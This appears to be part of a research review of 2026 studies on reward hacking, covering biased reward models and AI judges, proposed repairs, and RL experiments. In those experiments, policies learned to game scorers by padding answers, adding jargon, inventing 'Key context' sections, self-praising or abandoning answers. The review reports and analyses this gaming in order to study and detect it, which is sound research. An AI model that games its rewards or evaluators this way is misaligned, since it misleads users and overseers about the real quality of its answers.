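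The newer study *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) shows judges relying on a different kind of authority, a separate record that had gaps. Four AI judges checked whether documents were up to date, sometimes with the record and sometimes without it. With the record, they missed problems that they had caught from the texts alone. When the judges were warned that the record was incomplete, or when it was given a lower standing, Gemini and GPT-5.5 again caught most or all of the problems they had missed. Claude caught seven of the eight it had missed, though that change was not statistically significant. The false alarms also returned, which suggests that the judges had switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts instead of weighing the two. The test had only 24 pairs.

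Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, built a deliberately shallow scorer to see what it would reward. The scorer learned only from surface features of citations, not from whether the cited works existed. It scored the output of models with instruction and preference training higher than that of base models 86% of the time, and a check that held the number of citations fixed showed that it was rewarding quantity. The trained models also invented far more citations than the base models. Naboulsi did not vary the reward during training, so the study can't show that rewards caused the inventions.

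None of these experiments fully separates the effect of a citation from the effect of the claim's truth. The design of *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) could separate the two, because it pairs 110,282 true and false claims with both real and fabricated citations. The benchmark tests models' answers, not their verdicts as judges, but researchers could use the same four combinations to measure how many points a fake citation adds to a false claim's score.

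### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove the jargon preference by training the reward models further on new comparisons in which jargon always loses. They used GPT-4o to find training pairs in which neither answer contained jargon. GPT-4o then rewrote the rejected answer in technical language and left the chosen answer unchanged. They made 750 such pairs and mixed in 250 ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena, with jargon at its natural frequency, so that the reward models would not drift too far from normal data.

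The table shows how applying the same method to each feature separately changed the results. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals, in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
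| List formatting | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Agreement with the user | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

The jargon skew fell to about 22%, almost exactly the human rate, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. Miscalibration rose slightly for list formatting and for agreement with the user. The researchers attribute this to overcorrection, because the reward models had originally favoured those features no more than people did. The intervals for both increases include zero, so the increases could be due to chance.

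Most of the retrained model's improvement on jargon could come from a general penalty on jargon, with little improvement at recognising when jargon is useful. A scorer that picked jargon-heavy answers at random would disagree with the human majority about 15 points less often if it picked them in 22% of pairs instead of 47.5%. The model's actual disagreement rate fell by 17 points. The new pairs encourage a general penalty because the technical answer loses in all 750 of them. The retrained model might be worse for a physician who wanted the technical answer about blood pressure.

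Training on jargon, length and vagueness together worked about as well. Jargon skew fell to just over 23%, miscalibration fell by 15.1 points, and the RewardBench score fell by about 0.9%.

### Editing the reward model's final layer

*HARVE* is also the name of a repair that needs no retraining and changes only $w$, the list of weights in the reward model's final layer. A typical reward model turns a question and answer into a long list of numbers, the hidden state $h$. The final layer multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, giving the score $r = w^\top h$.

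First, the researchers find the three or four legal fault types on which a reward model does worst in a small training set. For each type, they take the pairs in which the hacked answer scored higher, subtract the good answer's hidden state from the hacked one's, and average the differences. This gives a direction that leads from good answers to the hacked answers that fooled the model. They then remove part of the weights that lies along these directions:

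$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w$$

Here $P$ picks out the part of $w$ that lies along the hacking directions, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit.

In an invented example with two-number vectors, the weights are $(2, 1)$, the good answer's hidden state is $(3, 0)$ and the hacked answer's is $(2, 3)$. The good answer scores 6 and the hacked one 7. The direction from good to hacked is $(-1, 3)$. With $\alpha = 1$, the weights become $(2.1, 0.7)$ and both answers score 6.3, because the final layer no longer responds to that direction. An $\alpha$ above 1 makes movement in that direction lower the score. With $\alpha = 1.25$, for example, the weights become $(2.125, 0.625)$, and the good answer scores 6.375 and the hacked one 6.125. The researchers chose $\alpha$ separately for each reward model, with values from 1.1 to 2.5.

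On the targeted faults, the good answer won about 62% of the time before the edit and 86% afterwards, averaged over the eight models. (The paper reports a gain of 21.1 points, but its results for individual models average about 24.) The better of two retraining methods, which used the same 157 training pairs mixed with 785 ordinary ones, reached about 70%. On untargeted faults, scores rose for five models and fell slightly for three. The edit also affected results on a separate benchmark, where GRM-Llama-3.2 improved from 32% to 64% on chat but fell from 36% to 29% on mathematics.

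The evidence on jargon itself is limited. The researchers targeted legalese padding, among other faults, in only two models, and estimated its direction from just four fooled pairs for one and three for the other. They also tested whether the hacking directions amounted to a general preference for polished, elaborate writing. Removing only a "style" direction left performance on the targeted faults about the same (down 0.8 points on average), while removing the full hacking directions raised it by 16.7 points, so there seems to be no single setting for professional tone that a developer could turn down.

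Fein and colleagues use nearly the same mathematics, but subtract the unwanted direction from the hidden state instead of the weights. The two calculations give identical scores when the final layer is linear and $\alpha$ is the same. Their version reduced biases linked to length, hedging and the order of answers, but worked poorly on sycophancy and on preferences for particular language models' styles, which didn't correspond to a single direction.

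Both approaches require a developer to name the bias first. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to propose explanations for why one answer outscored another. They check each proposal by adding the named feature to the losing answer and removing it from the winning one, then seeing whether both scores move as predicted. For one reward model, training raised the share of proposals that passed both checks from 32% to 48%. This method could find preferences that nobody thought to test, although about half of its proposals would still fail.

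### When removing one bias strengthens another

A repair to a scorer can pass every matched-pair test and still make a trained policy worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes how suppressing one bias can shift optimisation pressure to another feature that the scorer rewards.

An invented example shows how this could happen with jargon. Suppose a scorer gives 0.3 points for technical wording and 0.3 for a confident tone. Half of the starting model's answers are technical and cautious, and half are plain and confident. Both kinds score 0.3, so training leaves the mixture unchanged. A developer then removes the bonus for technical wording. Only the plain, confident answers still score 0.3, so training with $\beta = 0.1$ raises their share from 50% to 95%. If the cautious answers are accurate 80% of the time and the confident ones 60%, accuracy falls from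 70% to 61%.

A matched-pair test would show that the repair fully worked, because the score gap between technical and plain wording has gone from 0.3 to zero. The result would be the same if technical wording and confidence were unrelated in the starting model's answers, but in that case the repair would not make confident answers more common. Whether it does depends on which features occur together in the starting model's answers, which a test of the scorer alone doesn't measure.

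Lamparth and colleagues prove this more generally, using four cases that differ only in the starting model. Every measurement on a fixed set of test answers is identical across the four, even if the tester knows each answer's true quality. Yet after training, the same repair to the scorer succeeds in one case, succeeds with a side effect in another, shifts the bias without improving quality in a third, and overcorrects in the fourth. To tell these outcomes apart, researchers need to examine the answers that policies write after being optimised against the original scorer and against the repaired one.

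The team also observed substitution in a real training run that targeted length. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token. At the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, training left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the shift. Confidence probably rose partly because hedges add words, which the penalty discourages. Shorter answers also leave less room to work out a fact, which might explain some of the lost accuracy.

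Past efforts to remove length bias give further reason for caution. *ODIN* (2024) trained a reward model with two outputs, one for length and one for everything else, and discarded the length output before training the policy. This nearly eliminated the correlation between reward and length, and the resulting policies did better at a given length. But Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models penalise length, even though their developers had curated the training data only to remove a preference for long answers. On school mathematics problems, these models sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

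Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published repairs and found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere or overcorrecting. They recommend testing a repaired reward model by using it for best-of-n selection or a short training run, with at least two different starting models, and then measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness in the resulting answers. A test for semantic hacking should also measure the amount of jargon. Neither the jargon retraining nor HARVE has been tested this way, so their effect on the accuracy of a trained policy is unknown.

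## Training runs in which the reward's bias is known

Researchers can learn how a policy responds to a biased reward by building in the bias themselves and training the policy on that reward. Because they know which features earn extra points, they can tell a higher score from a better answer. Two experiments did this, one with legal questions and one with health and instruction-following tasks. In a third case, the bias was accidental, and the researcher traced it afterwards. All three compared the judge's score or training reward with a separate measure of correctness or quality, but only the legal experiment counted technical terms.

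All three used GRPO, an algorithm in which the policy writes a group of answers to each question, often eight. The algorithm converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Dividing by $\sigma_r$ means that even a small bias can matter. Suppose eight answers are equally good and one contains jargon that earns a bonus. Its advantage is about 2.5 whether the bonus is 0.5 points or 0.001, because the bonus is the only source of variation in the group. Other differences between the answers would raise $\sigma_r$ and weaken the effect of a small bonus.

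### A reward for looking like a lawyer

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 476 yes-or-no questions from the legal benchmark LegalBench. The questions covered topics such as hearsay, jurisdiction and contract clauses. The prompt told the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". The training reward was

$$r = 1.0\,\tilde{c} + 0.7\,\tilde{l} + 0.3\,\tilde{w}$$

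where $c$ is the number of citations in the answer, $l$ the number of legal terms and $w$ the number of words. The tilde means that each count is expressed in standard deviations above or below the starting model's average, with a cap of three in either direction. The starting model averaged 108 words with a standard deviation of about 67, so 67 extra words earned 0.3 points, and the length reward stopped growing at about 308 words. Whether the answer was correct had no effect on the reward.

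The average training reward rose from about −0.5 at the start to about 1.0 over the second half of training. Longer answers account for roughly 0.4 of that 1.0, so most of the rest must come from citations and legal terms. Sahoo and Shenk then tested the model on 320 other questions.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Gave an answer in the required format | 90.0% | 10.9% |
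| Correct, out of answers given | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Legal terms per answer | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Citations per answer | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Words per answer | 107 | 193 |

After training, the model mostly stopped answering. Before training, it got 160 questions right and 128 wrong, and gave no usable answer to 32. Afterwards, it got 23 right and 12 wrong, and left 285 unanswered. Because wrong answers fell by about 90%, a monitor that counted only errors would have recorded a large improvement.

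One contract question was about a clause that keeps the rest of an agreement in force if a court strikes down one part. The original model replied "Answer: Yes", which was correct. The trained model wrote 203 words explaining the clause and the doctrine behind it, but never answered the question. Its response contained no citations and none of the legal terms on the researchers' list, so the extra reward came from length alone.

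The model's higher accuracy on the questions it answered is weak evidence that it kept its legal knowledge. That accuracy was measured on about 35 answers, and its 95% confidence interval is 49% to 79%. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy on answered questions fell from 54% to 20%, but the trained model answered only five.

### Why the model stopped answering

Sahoo and Shenk give a proof that never answering is an optimal strategy under this reward. They assume that a policy can write equally long, citation-filled text with or without a final answer. The reward has no term for the answer, so leaving it out does not lower the score. A policy that never answers therefore scores at least as well as any other policy with the same average counts. It scores higher than a policy that sometimes responds with only "Answer: Yes", because that response earns about −1.1 points.

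The proof doesn't explain why this model stopped answering, because a policy that wrote the same long text and then gave the correct answer would also earn the maximum reward. The cause was probably the length limit. The training program cut off every response at 256 tokens (word fragments), but the length reward kept growing up to about 308 words, which takes more than 256 tokens. Responses grew from 136 tokens at step 5 to an average of 250 over the second half of training, so an answer at the end could easily fall beyond the limit.

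The model may have learned to avoid committing itself, or it may have been about to answer when the limit cut it off. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would distinguish the two, but Sahoo and Shenk left that for later work. Both would be reward hacking, though the second is easy to fix. Sahoo and Shenk suggest asking for the answer first and capping the length reward at a length below the limit. A reward for correctness would also help, but it would need a weight of more than about 2 points for a bare correct answer to score as well as a typical long non-answer.

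The experiment used one model, one random seed and one set of weights. Performance fell on all 16 types of question, and on nine of them the trained model got nothing right. On the set of 84 questions, accuracy fell from 50% at step 15 to 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45, which was less than a tenth of the way through training.

### A corrected citation figure and three diagnostics

In an earlier abstract of *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk reported that 89.3% of the trained model's citations were structurally implausible. The full paper corrects this. Their program scored each response by the share of its citations that looked well formed, and gave 0 to any response without a citation. The average over the 84 responses was 10.7%, which is what nine responses with plausible citations and 75 zeros would produce. The remaining 89.3% therefore mostly reflects responses that cited nothing.

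The program found 12 case names in those responses, and all 12 passed its check, which only requires each party's name to have at least three letters. One name, *Boxx v. Long*, appeared five times, which suggests a memorised pattern. *Bowers v. Hardy* resembles the real case *Bowers v. Hardwick*. *Shoe v. Washington* is probably a genuine citation of *International Shoe v. Washington* that the program shortened. Nobody has looked the citations up in a case database, so the number of false ones is unknown.

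This check, the Citation Plausibility Rate, is one of three diagnostics that Sahoo and Shenk propose for catching reward hacking before release. The second, the Confidence Theater Score, rates how lawyerly a response looks from 0 to 1, based on its citations, legal terms and length. It rose from 0.84 to 0.98, but it depends almost entirely on length. After training, nearly every response scored close to the maximum, so the score could no longer separate good responses from bad ones. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a diagnostic should not use the same features as the reward it monitors.

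The third, the Regret Gap, compares the rise in training reward with the rise in a reference score:

$$\text{Regret Gap} = \Delta_{\text{training}} - \alpha\,\Delta_{\text{reference}}$$

Each $\Delta$ is the rise in the smoothed reward or score since the start of training, and $\alpha$ converts between their scales. The researchers assume that the two rise together during the first tenth of training, and they estimate $\alpha$ from that period. The gap ended at about 1.1 points.

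The weakness here is the reference score, which gives 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. A model that never answers therefore averages 0, the same as one that guesses at random. On the 320 test questions, the average would have fallen only from 0.10 to 0.03 while the number of correct answers fell by 86%. In this run, the Regret Gap could show that the training reward was rising without any gain in correctness, but it could hardly show that the model had stopped answering.

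A medical experiment with a similar reward had a milder result, although it measured accuracy much less carefully. In *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models*, Mishra, Awasthi and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for length, varied vocabulary and punctuation. The average answer grew from 34 to 63 tokens, and the number of sentences per answer more than doubled. The length reward stopped growing at 50 words, well within the 200-token limit, so the model had no incentive to write so much that it left no room for its conclusions. The researchers saw no loss of factual quality, but they compared answers to only five questions by hand and ran no accuracy benchmark. The longer answers added new claims, such as the temperature at which a fever needs medical care, any of which could be wrong.

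### A judge with a planted preference

Most training rewards include some measure of quality, which the legal reward lacked. Wang, Hao and colleagues built a test environment, CHERRL, in which quality and a known bias both count. It puts their decomposition of a judge's score into practice by using two AI judges:

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

The first judge grades an answer against a rubric and gives it a clean score between 0 and 1. The second checks only for a chosen feature, setting $b$ to 1 if the answer contains it and 0 otherwise. The policy trains on the clean score plus $\alpha b$, with $\alpha = 0.5$ in the main runs. An answer with a clean score of 0.4 and the chosen feature therefore earns a reward of 0.9, more than an answer that scores 0.8 without the feature.

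The policy was Qwen3-4B, and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model served as both judges. The tasks came from VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, and HealthBench, which contains open-ended medical questions with rubrics. On each set, Wang and colleagues did a separate training run for each of four features: chosen words, a format, a friendly tone and self-praise. The chosen words were terms related to "empower" on VerInstruct and closing phrases such as "feel free" on HealthBench. The format was a three-part structure, and the self-praise was typically a closing remark that the answer met the user's needs.

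None of these features is technical jargon, though "empower" comes close to business jargon. The clean score also measures general quality, not just factual accuracy. Two of the researchers graded a sample of answers using the same rubrics and differed from the clean judge by 0.095 points on average. That is small next to a bonus of 0.5, but any bias the graders shared with the judge would not show up in the comparison.

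### How the start of hacking is dated

Wang and colleagues counted hacking as having started only when there was a gap between the biased and clean scores and the feature had also become common among the answers with the highest training reward. Since the bonus is either 0 or 0.5 points, the average gap is half the share of answers that earned it. If 20% of answers contain self-praise, for example, the gap is 0.10.

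They smoothed both measures over five training steps and tried three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for the feature's share of top answers (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). For each of the 12 combinations, they found the first step at which both measures passed. The most common of these steps became the reference onset, and the earliest and latest became the ends of its interval. On HealthBench, the onset for the chosen words was step 91, with an interval from 91 to 95. The format feature on VerInstruct spread more gradually, with an onset at step 301 and an interval from 301 to 443.

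The onset dates varied widely, and Wang and colleagues linked them to an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking had begun. It compares how common the feature is in successful and unsuccessful answers, where success means a clean score above 0.5:

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{s/(1-s)}{u/(1-u)}$$

Here $s$ is the share of successful answers that have the feature, and $u$ is the share of unsuccessful answers that have it. For example, if 20% of successful answers and 32% of unsuccessful answers contained self-praise, the odds would be 0.25 and 0.47, and the odds ratio would be 0.53. A ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in unsuccessful answers.

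The table shows the odds ratio and onset for each run in which hacking occurred, along with the trained model's score on a benchmark for the same kind of task (IFBench for instruction following and HealthBench for medicine).

| Training tasks | Feature with a bonus | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | None | – | – | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
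| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Chosen words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| HealthBench | None | – | – | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench | Chosen words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Friendly tone | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |

Within each set of tasks, a higher odds ratio went with an earlier onset. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature often appears in good answers, training for quality makes it more common, so the bonus takes effect sooner. With only six runs, this pattern is tentative. If it holds, a bonus for technical vocabulary would probably take effect early, since such vocabulary probably appears often in good medical and legal answers. A developer would also find the problem harder to notice, because the early rise in jargon would accompany a real rise in quality.

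Smaller bonuses delayed hacking but did not prevent it. For the chosen words on HealthBench, hacking began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 points, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0.

Once hacking had begun, every feature except the format spread quickly. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained policy to produce each feature, it produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95%. Jargon is probably easy to produce, because language models readily rewrite text in technical language when asked.

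Hacking did not appear in two of the eight settings, friendly tone on VerInstruct and the format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues think these features were so rare in the policy's normal answers that it would have needed much longer to find them. This fits the theoretical point that a bonus has little effect on a kind of answer that the starting model almost never writes.

### What the planted bonuses cost

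All six hacked models scored lower on the matching benchmark than the model trained without a bonus, but not all scored lower than the starting model, which had 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench. All three hacked VerInstruct models fell below their starting score. On HealthBench, the models with bonuses for chosen words and friendly tone finished slightly above 42.8. They lost most of the improvement that training would have brought without the hacking, but a developer who compared them only with the starting model would have seen modest progress.

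Self-praise took the longest to appear on both sets of tasks and lowered scores the most, by about 10 and 11 points compared with training without a bonus. How early a bias appears is therefore a poor guide to how harmful it will be.

Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which an AI judge compares two models' answers, gave a misleading result in one case. The VerInstruct model that had learned self-praise scored 10.5, while the model trained without a bonus scored 8.5, although it was much better at following instructions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the hacked model's style happened to suit the judge.

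### Reading the training log for the onset

Ordinary training has no clean score to compare with the training reward. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent to detect hacking without one. It reads a log of the questions, rubrics, answers, training steps and overall scores, but cannot see the clean scores or the bonuses.

The agent first compares early answers with late ones and looks for a feature that has become common among high-scoring answers. It then counts how often that feature occurs at several points in training and examines more steps within the stretch where the count rises. The agent can write and run its own analysis programs, and it keeps a record of its hypotheses. If none holds up, it stops without raising an alert.

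The comparison included Claude Code, a general coding agent, which was given the same log and run on several models. It also included a simpler monitor that read the policy's reasoning and answers at 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately. The table shows the total errors across six hacked runs.

| Detector | Steps from the reference onset | Steps outside the onset interval | Runs missed |
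|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 |
| Specialised agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet | 269 | 86 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus | 274 | 224 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku | 420 | 329 | 0 |
| Isolated-step monitor | 217 (three runs) | 172 | 3 |
| Isolated-step monitor with scores | 300 (three runs) | 255 | 3 |

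Most of the best agent's error came from the gradual format run, where its estimate was 82 steps late but still inside the interval. On the other five runs it was off by 4 to 16 steps. Claude Code did worse with the same underlying model, so the search procedure seems to help. The isolated-step monitors missed all three hacked HealthBench runs, probably because a polite closing line looks suspicious only when nearly every answer ends with one.

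The agent was better at identifying when the hacking occurred than what form it took. It described the bias toward a friendly tone as padding with comments about the answer, and one version labelled self-praise on HealthBench as a format template. All six runs contained hacking, so the test can't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a run without it.

Even if it worked perfectly, the agent could not show whether the answers are accurate. It can find that a type of wording became common and that high-scoring answers contain it, but jargon could produce the same trend whether the answers are accurate or false. A developer could use the agent's estimate of when the trend began to choose which checkpoints to fact-check. This would cost about five cents per run.

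### An accidental case

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes reward hacking in an experiment that wasn't designed to produce it. Su trained each of four models with four mixtures of rewards, for 16 runs in all. One reward came from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several articles. GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference answer and gave 1 point if it judged the answer correct.

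In one run, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA. Scores changed little for about 400 steps. Then the share of HotpotQA answers that the judge marked correct jumped from about 30% to about 95%. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions kept out of training, the share jumped from about 5% to about 95%. The same kind of judge graded both sets, so the SimpleQA results were not an independent check.

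Su tested the judge's verdicts by checking whether each answer contained the reference answer or its main words. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, the judge marked 31.3% of answers correct, about six times the starting model's share but well below the 95% on the training curve. Factual accuracy had stayed roughly the same, as 6.7% of all answers contained the reference answer, compared with 8.0% for the starting model. (Su's summary gives 6.7% as the share of answers *marked correct* that contained it, but the results table gives it as a share of all answers.) Among the answers marked correct, 85% lacked the reference answer.

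The word-matching test can miss a correct paraphrase or accept an answer that mentions the right name but rejects it. These errors are unlikely to explain so large a gap, because the test marked slightly more of the starting model's answers correct than the judge did. Su also ran the judge five times on the same answers. The share marked correct stayed between 32% and 34%, and at least 95% of answers received the same grade every time. The judge's mistakes were consistent, so a model can learn to exploit them during training in a way that it can't exploit random ones.

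The hacked model learned to write longer answers with headings, bullet points, bold text and labelled sections. On HotpotQA, 55% of its answers included made-up "Key context" sections, compared with at most 13% in the other runs. This invented background goes beyond formatting because it can make an answer sound well researched. Su did not count technical terms, so the case shows how a professional appearance can earn reward but not how much vocabulary contributed.

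### Changing the format and keeping the content

Su tested whether formatting alone could raise scores by having GPT-4o add headings and bullet points to existing answers without changing their content. The original judge then graded the reformatted answers. Su repeated the test with GPT-5 doing the reformatting. The table gives the percentage of answers marked correct for the starting model and the hacked one.

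| Answers | Original | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Hacked model, SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Starting model, HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Hacked model, HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

Reformatting added 7 to 17 points to the score of every model that had not learned the trick. It lowered the hacked model's score in three of four tests. Su's explanation is that the model's answers already had nearly the ideal style for this judge, but that doesn't fit the fourth test, SimpleQA with GPT-4o, where its score rose 10 points.

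The test depends on the reformatting leaving the content unchanged, but GPT-4o and GPT-5 can answer many of the questions themselves and could have corrected a wrong name or added a missing fact. The starting model gained more when GPT-5 did the reformatting, which content changes would explain as well as better formatting would. Su did not report how many of the reformatted answers contained the reference answer. A stricter design would compare two rewrites of each answer, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did for jargon, one with headings and one in plain paragraphs.

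Su later replaced the judge's long instructions, which included many worked examples, with a five-line prompt asking whether the two answers meant the same thing. None of the many runs after that showed the problem. The shorter prompt may have fixed it, but the new judge's verdicts were also less random, and only one of the 16 original runs had the problem.

### From planted biases to ordinary training

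Planted biases provide strong evidence of cause. In CHERRL, the runs with and without a bonus differed only in the bonus, so the bonus must have made the chosen features spread. The results also show that it matters whether the reward includes quality. Correct answers nearly disappeared under the legal reward, which ignored correctness. CHERRL's reward included a clean score, however, and two of the six hacked models still improved slightly on their starting point.

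These experiments can't show how often ordinary training goes wrong, because the researchers chose the size of the bias. CHERRL's bonus was worth half of the entire quality scale. The rate at which a real judge's weakness gets exploited also depends on the policy, as Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, demonstrated with mathematics problems. They studied judges that sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a single bracket or the words "Thought process:". For each type of worthless answer they calculated its exposure, which is the expected number of times per training step that the policy would write it and the judge would accept it:

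$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times a$$

where $N$ is the number of answers per step (256 here), $p$ the share of the policy's answers that are of this type and $a$ the share of those that the judge accepts. A type that makes up 4% of answers and fools the judge half the time has an exposure of about 5. One that makes up 0.5% and always fools the judge has an exposure of about 1.3. The first should take over sooner, even though the judge is worse at catching the second.

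In the main experiment, 12 runs ended in exploitation. In all 12, the type with the highest exposure took hold first, while the type that the judge accepted most often did so in only six. Exploitation happened only on hard problems, where most answers in a group earn no reward, so a worthless answer that the judge accepts gets a large advantage.

Lyu and colleagues had to plant the worthless answers in the policy's earlier training data, because it almost never wrote them by itself. Only 19 of 174,760 ordinary answers were of these types, and none became established within 300 steps in three control runs without planting. This is less of an obstacle for jargon. Sahoo and Shenk's policy started with fewer than one legal term per ten answers, and that rate grew more than elevenfold without any planting. A starting model probably uses technical terms far more often on medical questions, so even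 a small bonus for them would affect many answers from the first step.

Lyu and colleagues caution that planting does not reproduce how such behaviour arises spontaneously. Su's case did arise spontaneously, but it was one run in 16 with a small model, and the other three models trained on the same reward showed no sign of it.

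## Training runs graded by medical and scientific rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions without planting any bias in the reward. A weak AI judge increasingly credited answers for criteria they did not meet. A strong judge mostly avoided this, but the rubrics still rewarded long answers with more false claims, and judges that did not see the rubric preferred the untrained model. The study measured reward, quality ratings, and the number of true and false claims, but not jargon.

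### The reward and its judges

The main policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained it separately on 12,519 medical and 19,806 scientific questions from RubricHub, a public collection in which language models wrote the rubrics. An AI judge marks each criterion $k$ as true of the answer ($g_k = 1$) or not ($g_k = 0$), and the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

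The weight $w_k$ is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. Every weight in these data was positive, so the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the judge marked as met.

GPT-4o-mini served as the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 provided the reference score. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while the strong judge agreed on 92% of both. The weak judge erred mostly by passing criteria that the panel failed. In science, these errors made up 20% of its verdicts, while another 4% failed criteria that the panel passed.

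The panel is also made up of language models, so the researchers compared its grades with pass-or-fail marks from medical and scientific experts. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the panel members scored 79 to 81, the strong judge 80, and the weak judge 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The experts agreed with the strong judge about as often as with the panel, so when the two disagree, it's unclear which is right.

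### The exploitation rate

A rising reward can mean better answers, a more thoroughly fooled judge, or both. To separate these, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at checkpoints 25 training steps apart and picked out the criteria that had newly earned credit since the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of that new credit, by weight, that all three panel models reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

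Suppose an answer about exercise and blood pressure newly earns credit for three criteria: stating that the effect is small (weight 5), explaining the mechanism (3) and suggesting a check-up (2). If all three panel models find that the answer doesn't explain the mechanism, the rate is 3/10, or 30%. If any of them accepts the explanation, the rate is zero.

With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, earned higher panel scores when trained with the weak judge on medical questions. However, their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

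The rate could also rise without a drop in quality, because once a policy has earned the credits within its reach, more of the new ones come from chance changes in a noisy judge's verdicts. But scores on HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians, suggest that quality did suffer. With the weak judge, the medical policy's score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. (The paper says a quarter, but its table implies a fifth.) With the strong judge, the score reached 31.9 and finished at 31.6.

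### Three kinds of grading error

The four main runs produced 53,447 credits that the whole panel rejected. For each one, GPT-5.4 wrote a sentence explaining why the judge had gone wrong, and a smaller model sorted the explanations.

In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. For example, the criterion might ask for two effects of exercise on blood vessels when the answer gave only one. In another 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer didn't state, such as the reason for a recommendation. In the remaining 29%, the judge accepted a related idea, or only the correct general topic, in place of the specific claim.

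Jargon could most easily exploit the last kind of error, matching on topic alone, which made up 21% of all cases. The empty answer about blood pressure got past a lax judge this way. These matches resemble the repetition of rubric keywords that Shan and Shao describe, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not check how many of the answers used technical terms.

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one. Both made the same kinds of errors in nearly the same proportions, in both subjects and throughout training.

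### A warning signal from the model's own probabilities

Calculating the exploitation rate takes three expensive models at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs no judge. They show the policy the rubric and have it write ten answers $y$ to each question $x$. They then measure how probable the policy finds those same answers with and without the rubric in view:

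$$\Delta = \text{average of } \left[\, \ell(y \mid x) - \ell(y \mid x, \text{rubric}) \,\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. If an answer averages −0.8 with the rubric and −1.1 without it, the gap is −0.3. A gap closer to zero means the policy's ordinary answers have become more like those it writes when given the rubric.

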